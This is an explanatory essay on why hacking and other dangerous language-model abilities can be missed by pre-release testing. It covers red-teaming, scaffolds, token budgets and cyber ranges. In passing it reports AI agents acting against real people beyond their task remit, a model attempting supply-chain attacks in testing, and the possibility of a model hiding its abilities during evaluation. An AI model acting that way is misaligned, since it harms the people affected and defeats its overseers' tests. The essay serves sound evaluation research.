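# Why dangerous capabilities in language models can be missed before release, and the argument that only wide use reveals them

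## How models are tested before release, and where the argument comes from

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Before releasing a new model, a developer usually tests it, partly for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as hacking. Researchers disagree about how much those tests can establish. In February 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it. A company could therefore build a model that is good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

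A company might not know what its own language model can do, because nobody programs the skills in one at a time. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Amodei said of such models that "we grow them more than we build them". The developer gathers a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and has computers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it gets better at guessing the next word. The model may pick up any skill that improves its guesses. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the summer of 2023, Amodei gave the example of a text that reads "two plus two equals" and continues with "four". A model that predicts text well therefore has to get some arithmetic right.

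A finished model's output depends on the prompt, the text a user gives it, and partly on luck. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one run and a broken one on the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured this effect in Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public computer code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one try at each, and 70.2% at least once with 100 tries at each. For three of the problems, they give the chance that a single answer is right as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Someone who gave Codex the third problem ten times would most likely conclude that the model could not solve it.

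When training ends, the developer has no list of what the model can do and can only find out by giving it tasks.

### What developers do before release

Testing routines differ between companies, but the parts are fairly standard. The easiest part to run is a question set, in which a tester gives the model a large batch of exam-style questions and a program marks the answers. Practical tasks take more effort because the model has to accomplish something. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran every program that Codex wrote against a set of automatic checks, about eight per problem. Tests for dangerous abilities use more realistic tasks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how testers tried GPT-4 on cybersecurity operations and on purchasing certain chemical compounds before OpenAI released it in 2023. A team from the nonprofit Alignment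 Research Center examined whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help.

Another method is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model show harmful abilities or conduct. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a red-teaming project in biology. The company and outside specialists first defined what information would be dangerous, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be to matter. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who learned how to converse with the model and get around its refusals. They used a secure interface without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. One aim was to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that staff could repeat on later models. The experts found that the model could sometimes produce detailed, expert-level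 knowledge, though infrequently in most of the areas they studied.

Some testers come from outside the company. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between giving independent researchers access to explore the model and commissioning a formal audit, in which an outside body judges whether the model is safe to deploy. In 2023 they thought the supply of such auditors was underdeveloped. After testing, the developer publishes a report, usually called a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys a system. These reports have become long, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model from Anthropic, runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

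These tests look for several different things that are easy to confuse. A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause severe harm if someone used it. Shevlane and colleagues list cyber-offence as one example, meaning the ability to find weaknesses in hardware, software or data, write code to exploit them, and then act effectively inside a network while evading detection. Propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. A model might be able to write a working attack but almost never write one unless a user asks.

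A safeguard is training or filtering that makes a model refuse or blocks its answers, without removing the underlying ability. Amodei told Patel that the training methods of 2023 did not remove worrying knowledge and that the model "is just taught not to output" it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Testing Fable 5 for hacking skill therefore largely measures its safeguards.

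### The remarks of February 2023

Microsoft had just opened its new Bing search assistant to an invited group, and within about a week the chatbot had called one user a threat to its security and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, also carried by the Connecticut newspaper The Day, reported these episodes alongside remarks Amodei had made on stage that week at a conference on generative AI.

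Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, spoke about GPT-3, the language model that the company released in 2020. In the newspaper's paraphrase, OpenAI discovered during training that GPT-3 had abilities nobody had anticipated, such as speaking Italian and writing Python code. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said a developer has to "deploy it to a million people before you discover some of the things" a model can do. He also said one worry is that someone could make a model that is very good at cyberattacks and "not even know that I've made that".

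Other accounts support the Python story. Amodei repeated it that September in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), recalling that Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had scraped and that the company had not worked to produce the skill. Chen and colleagues, including Amodei, also report that GPT-3, in an early look, could write simple programs from short descriptions without being explicitly trained to.

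The website story is harder to trace because Amodei named nobody. It was most likely about Sharif Shameem, a developer who in July 2020 showed GPT-3 turning plain descriptions of a page into JSX, an extension of JavaScript for laying out web pages. AI Business' *Open AI’s GPT-3 language model is blowing minds* describes a tool of this kind, which produced code for "a button that looks like a watermelon". In a July 13 tweet that AIhub reproduces, Shameem says he had to write only two samples to show the model what he wanted. GPT-3 was then in a private test. According to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, access went first to a few companies and researchers, and then to people OpenAI invited from a waiting list.

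These examples support the claim less well than they seem to. OpenAI's own staff found the Italian and the Python before any release. If Shameem is the right match, someone in a small invited group made the third discovery within weeks, using two worked samples. None of these discoveries took a million people. The website skill was also not very far from what OpenAI already knew, since a model that writes Python is an obvious thing to try on JavaScript. The episode does show that OpenAI had not tried it, or not in that way, and that an outsider with a different project did.

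Amodei repeated the point more carefully that summer in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), telling a US Senate subcommittee that it was "not currently easy" to understand fully what bad behaviors a system is capable of "without broadly deploying it to users". In the spoken version, which Fox News reported, he added that broad deployment "is what creates the risk". In the same testimony, he asked Congress to require models to pass safety tests before release and to fund research on measurement, arguing that the science of testing AI was in its infancy.

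In these statements, "bad behaviors" conflates what a model can do with what it tends to do. Amodei told Patel that you can ask a model a million things and still miss the "millionth and one thing that does something crazy", and the example that followed was Bing. Bing's declarations of love were strange conduct, but they did not reveal a skill its makers had overlooked. The cyberattack worry is about an overlooked skill, and evidence that users bring out strange conduct does not automatically show that they will reveal one.

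### Predictable averages and unpredictable skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that Amodei co-wrote, had made a fuller case for this idea a year earlier. A model's average error in predicting text, which researchers call its loss, falls so regularly as the developer adds computing power, data and parameters that the developer can forecast it before paying for the training. Particular skills don't improve as predictably. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than conditions on a given day.

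That contrast gives Amodei's argument only limited support, because it concerns forecasts made before a model exists. Once the 175-billion-parameter model has been trained, anyone can find out whether it can do arithmetic by giving it a page of sums.

Ganguli and colleagues also make a separate, more important claim about finished models. They argue that because a language model accepts any input on any subject, whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to supply an input that requires them, and that neither makers nor users may be aware of most of what a model can do. One of their two illustrations is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game. Its makers had adapted GPT-3 to tell adventure stories, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject.

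The other illustration is their own experiment. They took data on defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked language models to predict who would reoffend, a use they oppose. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, at 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm built to score such risks. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's. The bias matters, and so does the finding that a general text predictor could do the task nearly as well as a specialised tool. Ganguli and colleagues think models probably have many other such skills that nobody has discovered.

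Players discovered what AI Dungeon could do after its release, while a few researchers discovered the crime predictions without public involvement, using a dataset to test a suspicion. Even if an ability stays hidden until someone asks for it, it doesn't follow that the public has to do the asking.

### The argument, step by step

Amodei made the case in a few spoken sentences. Written out, it goes like this:

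1. A failed attempt to show an ability does not prove that the ability is absent.
2. Testers can make only a small and unrepresentative part of the attempts that users will make.
3. Wide use supplies the missing attempts and makes the results known.
4. So some abilities become known only after wide release.
5. So rules that act on what developers know before release will miss some of them.

Premise 1 is hard to deny as a matter of logic, and GPT-3 gives a mild example. It could write simple programs, yet it scored 0% on the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues later wrote. Those problems were harder than the early demonstrations, so the two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the zero would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Still, a long run of failures by skilled people who badly want to succeed is evidence that a capability is absent, even if it isn't proof. The open question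 is how strong that evidence is, given that wording, tools and effort all change what a model manages to do.

Premise 2 is strongest when testing and public use are compared only by scale. Anthropic's biology project took some 150 hours of expert time, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Yet being unrepresentative can also be an advantage for testers. Most users want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email, whereas the experts were looking for one kind of ability, knew what it would look like, and worked without the public version's enforcement tools. For a rare specialist skill, an hour of their time may be worth a great many hours of ordinary use, though the number of users doesn't show how many.

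Premise 3 contains two claims, and the second is weaker. Shameem had good reason to show off a website generator in public, but a criminal who finds that a model is good at breaking into banks has a strong incentive to keep quiet, so the ability could be in use for some time before the developer hears of it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor a released model's inputs and outputs and to set up systems for reporting incidents. The public also can't test abilities that the developer has blocked. Users of Fable 5 were trying a model with its cybersecurity answers blocked, which makes wide use a poorer test of that ability than it was of GPT-3's ability to make web pages.

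These doubts also apply to steps 4 and 5. The word "only" in step 4 adds another, because it requires that better testing would have missed the ability, as well as that users found it first.

The argument can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that users will sometimes discover an ability first, given the tests that developers actually run. The strong reading is that no one can know of such abilities before wide use, meaning use by hundreds of thousands of people or more, however good the tests. Amodei's February sentence uses the strong wording "have to" but limits the claim to "some of the things". The Senate testimony fits the weak reading throughout. "Not currently easy" describes the state of a young science, and it would make little sense to ask Congress for tests that a model must pass, or for money to improve them, if no test could ever reveal the danger. If the weak reading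 is right, better tests would catch more of these abilities before release, but if the strong one is right, regulators can discover the danger only through the release that creates it.

GPT-3's websites support only the weak reading. The best support for something stronger is another discovery about the same model. Shevlane and colleagues point out that many months after GPT-3 appeared, researchers showed that it did significantly better on some problems when the prompt led it to write out its reasoning in steps. To find this in early 2020, a tester would have had to invent the technique first. This limits what anyone can learn before release, and more staff or a longer question set might not have removed that limit. But the people who found the technique were researchers running experiments. They had time and a new idea that the first testers lacked, and neither requires a million users.

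## What it means to say that a model can do something

Whether GPT-3 already had the abilities that step-by-step prompts later brought out depends on what it means for a model to be able to do something.

A useful definition is that a model can do a task for a given actor if that actor, with the tools, skill, money and access they have, can get the task done with it. A security firm that lets a model run for a week might break into a company's network with it, while a hobbyist with a free account and one evening might fail. A finding that a model cannot do a task is therefore incomplete unless it also states who was using the model and with what resources.

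Let s(c) be the share of attempts that succeed under conditions c, which include the prompt, the tools, the computing budget, any extra training and the skill of the person using the model. A test measures s only for the few sets of conditions that the testers tried. A group of attackers can achieve at most the highest value of s across all the conditions they could arrange. If they can arrange whatever the testers arranged, the testers' best score is a lower bound on that value. It is an upper bound only if the testers' conditions were at least as good as the best the attackers could arrange.

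### Lower bounds without upper bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this asymmetry to make a general case against relying on tests. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that when a model completes a task, the testers know for certain that it can do at least that much, but they are more cautious about what this shows about other tasks. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set. But a real break-in isn't drawn from that set, and the model may do much better at it than it did on the test.

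Even a success needs some checking, since a model that has memorised a published answer can pass a test without having the skill.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether the model could have done better. More training, better software around the model or a new way of prompting it could turn a failure into a success. The model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills as it works. They conclude that testing cannot set an upper bound on ability, and they think more thorough testing won't help as long as testers judge ability by watching what a model does.

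Failed attempts can't prove that a model lacks an ability, but a long run of them is still evidence, and its strength depends on how varied the attempts were. A tester who rewords the same prompt two hundred times may learn little more than they would from one attempt. New wording can help a lot, as it did with GPT-3, but it leaves the scaffold, the computing budget, the model's training, the tester's expertise and the choice of tasks unchanged. Researchers have measured how much ability each of these can hide, though they have measured some much better than others.

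### The software around the model

A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Without one, a model looking for a flaw in a program can read the code but can't run anything to check its guess, so it may fail because it lacks tools rather than skill.

The standard example dates from 2024. Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, which tested whether language models could find and exploit flaws in the way programs handle memory. No model came close to passing, according to SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, then described a scaffold called Naptime, which they built to have models reproduce the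 systematic approach of a human security researcher. Barnett and Thiergart report that with Naptime, the same GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the overflows on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. On a second group of tests, covering more advanced memory flaws, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*.

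Most of the first gain came on a single attempt, so repeated tries can't explain it. The 5% was far from a fixed property of GPT-4 Turbo. The 100% came on tests that always contain a flaw and a known way of reaching it, as the Project Zero researchers pointed out. They called what the model was doing "admittedly rather basic" and saw a large gap between that and attacking real systems unaided. The example matters for Amodei's argument because a few specialists with better tools overturned the first result without any change to the model.

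The Naptime comparison was between two teams' scaffolds, and the teams could have differed in other ways. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace, an independent researcher, registered the predictions in advance and tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 tasks, with three attempts at each. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting. In the three-role scaffold, the same model served as a planner that divided up the task, an actor that did the pieces, and a rater that reviewed the work. The third scaffold had the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with the simplest scaffold and 84% with the three-role one.

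That 28-point difference is the largest in the study, and it leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap fell to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also came with slightly different tools, so part of the difference may come from the tools rather than the way the model worked. And since each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, chance alone will produce some gap even where the scaffold makes no difference. Still, several of the gaps are too large for chance to explain.

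Barnett and Thiergart thought the choice of scaffold might matter less as models improved, because later models would have more training in working independently, but they called this prediction very uncertain. Starace expected the same and found it only on easier tasks, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of three Claude models, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a gap of 17 points on the harder tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6. One plausible reason is that a strong model can solve an easy task with any scaffold but has room to benefit from help on a hard one. The results on harder tasks are more relevant to dangerous abilities, which mostly involve hard tasks.

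All five models were on sale at about the same time, so the experiment compares strong models with weak ones rather than new models with old ones. Research on computing budgets is more relevant to whether newer models are easier to test.

### The computing budget

A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and each token costs money. Testers therefore limit the tokens, steps or time a model can use on a long task. If the limit is too low, the run ends before the model has finished and counts as a failure.

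For years, giving a model a larger budget of tokens or steps hardly mattered in hacking tests, because models lost track of what they were doing and wasted the extra. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed around November 2025. The study is by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, working with Irregular, a security lab. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model.

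Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, which nobody has shown, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

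An attacker can afford long runs more easily than a tester can. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a run 25 times as long might cost up to $1,500. A criminal gang trying to get into one bank could easily pay that, but running 70 tasks five times each at that price would cost a tester around half a million dollars. Some models are also far cheaper than others. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download.

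Extra budget doesn't help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them also at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of tasks outside hacking. They set token limits well above the usual ones, had the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and let it submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows the models' average gain from the extra tokens.

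| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
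| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because the usual token budgets were already large. HealthBench is more informative because its budget grew more than 600-fold and scores barely changed, which is decent evidence that a shortage of tokens wasn't holding the models back. So testers can sometimes find out whether a condition is hiding ability by relaxing it and checking whether the score changes.

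McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI data on 71 hacking puzzles. All ten models in that data were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. On a longer simulated attack, three of five models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Hacking is the ability that worried Amodei, and nobody has yet found the number of tokens at which the best models stop getting better at these puzzles.

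One objection is that the scoring was generous, since it counted a single right answer among hundreds of submissions as a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and only 9.3 when it was not. Generous scoring is misleading for medical advice, because a patient has no such feedback, but it is the more realistic kind for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt to get into a system worked.

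McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solve harder tasks at large budgets, and solve them more reliably. On this evidence, newer models are in one respect harder to test, because a fixed, modest budget will tend to miss more of what models can do with each generation.

### Training, expertise and the choice of tasks

Further training can turn a failing model into a capable one. Codex, with its extra training on code, solved many of the programming problems on which GPT-3 had scored zero. It is debatable whether training on that scale draws out an existing ability or adds a new one. The distinction matters for a company that sells access to a model but keeps it on its own computers, because the company controls what further training customers can do. Once people can download the model, they can train it however they like, and the harm they can do is much the same whether the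 ability was drawn out or added.

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that testers could use such training themselves, to bring out dangerous abilities before an attacker does. This works for known attacks, but they point out that it can't bring out a kind of attack nobody has invented, because there are no examples to train on.

The tester's expertise is harder to isolate, since a skilled tester's main contribution is often a better scaffold. Starace cites a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) that compared low-effort and high-effort attempts to get results from Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model completed 33% of a standard set of software repairs with low effort and 62.2% with high effort. High-effort attempts take a lot of engineers' time, so testers ration them. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds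 for two of the models it tested and did less for the others.

Academic researchers usually do much less. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. They scored each paper's models on an index of general ability and compared them with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about 4 points a year. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts included conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% reported whether that feature was on.

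The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also say they don't know whether any particular finding would change with a better model. But small handicaps can add up. In one of their illustrations, a study reaches only 90% of the possible performance on each of nine counts. If the losses multiply, the study measures 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what the model could do. This is only a rough figure, since real handicaps overlap and partly offset one another, but it is still a good reason to distrust claims in headlines that AI cannot do something.

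What a model appears able to do also depends on which tasks the testers choose. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for the 2026 OpenAI model on several sets of hacking challenges. The model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one set at least once and averaged 59% on another. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Depending on the set, a reader could conclude that the model was nearly perfect or rather limited. The model also did better on the hard FrontierCyber challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human experts' sense of difficulty may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. It is therefore risky to infer from a failure on one task that the model would fail on another that looks harder.

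A test's format can also hide ability. In capture-the-flag puzzles, the usual kind of hacking test, the model must find a hidden piece of text in a small, artificial system. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved beyond these puzzles because they are unrealistic, limited in complexity and bad at representing defenders who are watching. A model might be excellent at working its way through a large network for days, but short puzzles would never show it.

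A large public has its clearest advantage here, because users bring tasks that no tester has thought of, such as Shameem's website generator. They hardly vary the other conditions, since someone typing into a chat window gets the company's scaffold, a limited budget and a model that they can't retrain, with its safeguards on. Far fewer people build new scaffolds or use millions of tokens on one problem, and a developer can hire some of them before release.

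### When a model passes the hardest test

A test can also stop being useful because a model does so well that its score no longer shows how capable it is. Researchers call this saturation. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, whose company uses AI to attack systems and find their weaknesses, as saying that public hacking tests were "totally saturated" by late 2025. Slater said his company's AI agents had beaten every one of them within four weeks.

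AISI responded by building harder tests. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three runs out of ten. A newer version completed the same range in six runs out of ten and a second range, a simulated industrial control system, in three out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

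AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy. Unlike in its earlier ranges, it did not leave a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

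Both models had a 100% success rate, so that measure could no longer show which was better. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model is therefore more efficient at this task, but these figures don't show whether it could also have broken into a harder network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about the result. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside, so the test supports a slightly weaker claim than "broke in from outside". AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and cautions that GPT-5.6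 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Strong models may now depend less on elaborate scaffolds for hacking, though they may still need them for other tasks. In these runs, AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. In 2024, Project Zero's researchers had to give GPT-4 Turbo the tools it needed. If a model can make its own tools, a tester with a plain scaffold will miss less. AISI's observation doesn't come from a controlled comparison, but it points the opposite way from Starace's results on GAIA's harder tasks.

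Even a harder test doesn't solve this problem. FrontierCyber is far from saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It solved none of the elite challenges. Zero Energy didn't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and this result doesn't either, because it depends on one lab's budget, scaffold and expertise, much as Meta's 5% did.

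### Bounding what attackers can do

To assess misuse, testers need to know the most that a real attacker could get out of a model, rather than the most it could ever do, because attackers also have limited skill, money and time. If testers work under conditions at least as favourable as any attacker's and still fail, they have an upper bound on what those attackers can do. For example, they might conclude that no group with less than a given budget and level of skill, using the public version of the model, can do a particular task within the next few months.

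Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, but only if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, across every route to harm that an attacker might use. The most promising way to achieve this is to give testers something attackers don't have, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the means to train it for the dangerous task. AISI had this kind of advantage with Zero Energy, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. If the Astra models had failed under those conditions, that would have been more reassuring than a failure by the public version.

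In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought that actual testing fell well short of their condition, and some of their reasons have grown stronger since. Testers lose their advantage if someone steals the model, and Barnett and Thiergart doubted that AI companies could stop a determined government from doing so. Testers never have that advantage with an open-weight model, because an attacker can retrain it and run it without safeguards for as long as they like. The Decoder reports that such models are about seven months behind the best closed ones on The Last Ones.

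Barnett and Thiergart also expected that testers could outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state's intelligence services, whose abilities are secret. They thought this mattered less while models were no better than human experts, because a capable government would find it easier to do the hacking itself. That argument looks weak given that a median run through Zero Energy costs $168.

Testers also work under restrictions that attackers ignore. AISI used to give models internet access during hacking tests, to match the tools that an attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened control over internet access after an incident in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The internet was off throughout the Zero Energy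 runs. This precaution is sensible, but it made the testers' conditions better than an attacker's in one way and worse in another, so a failure would not give a clean upper bound on what the model can do.

The argument is also weaker for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out, or hide its abilities during the test.

Bounded claims are still useful, but they have to name the attackers they cover and carry a date, because a better scaffold can overturn them, as Naptime overturned Meta's result. Developers already rely on judgements of this kind. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had critical hacking ability, the top level in its safety framework. This standard requires evidence of safety, so the company can act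 before anyone has demonstrated the danger. But if testing could never give grounds for ruling an ability out, the same statement would apply to every model OpenAI has made, and the announcement about Astra would have been uninformative.

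## How much a clean record of repeated and reworded prompts can show

Premise 2 of Amodei's argument is that testers can try only a small, unrepresentative sample of what users will try. The effect of the sample's size is easy to estimate roughly, but the effect of its being unrepresentative is much harder to estimate and matters more.

### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its answers, and a tester collects n independent answers, meaning that knowing how one turned out doesn't help to predict another. The probability that a single answer doesn't show the behaviour is 1 − p, and the probability that none of the n answers shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

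If a behaviour appears once in a million answers, ten thousand prompts have about a 1% chance of showing it. A million prompts have about a 63% chance, and it takes three million to reach 95%. If Amodei's million users sent one prompt each, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that none of them saw it.

A tester with a clean record still has to work out how large p could be. Testers usually rule out only those values of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the largest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After ten thousand clean answers, p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate in the example. If each of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems weekly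 sent one prompt a week from the same mix, a behaviour that common would appear about 210,000 times a week.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of safety tests. The table gives the chance that a test finds no harmful answers from a model that produces them at the stated rate. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100.

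| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these figures partly to defend testing. A clean record can be good evidence about common failures, though it gives a developer almost no information about rare ones. If a tester is unsure whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14, which is a lot to learn from an afternoon's testing. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same run multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

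The rate p also depends on which prompts people send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce wastefully long or repetitive output in response to artificial prompts. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

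This dependence can help testers, because a skilled team may succeed far more often than ordinary users at drawing out harm. Kaur gives an invented example in which a red-teaming campaign would draw harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. On a fixed list of prompts, the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often. A single campaign that found no harm would then be as strong evidence of an acceptable model as about 4,400 clean prompts from the list. In this way, 150 hours of expert time could outweigh a very large amount of ordinary use.

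To find out whether a real team is that good, someone has to test the team on a model known to have the ability and count how often they bring it out. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their teams succeed. Without that figure, a reader of a system card can't tell whether the experts' failure was informative. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a campaign as a separate trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one based on the last answer, the whole series counts as one trial.

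### What rewording adds

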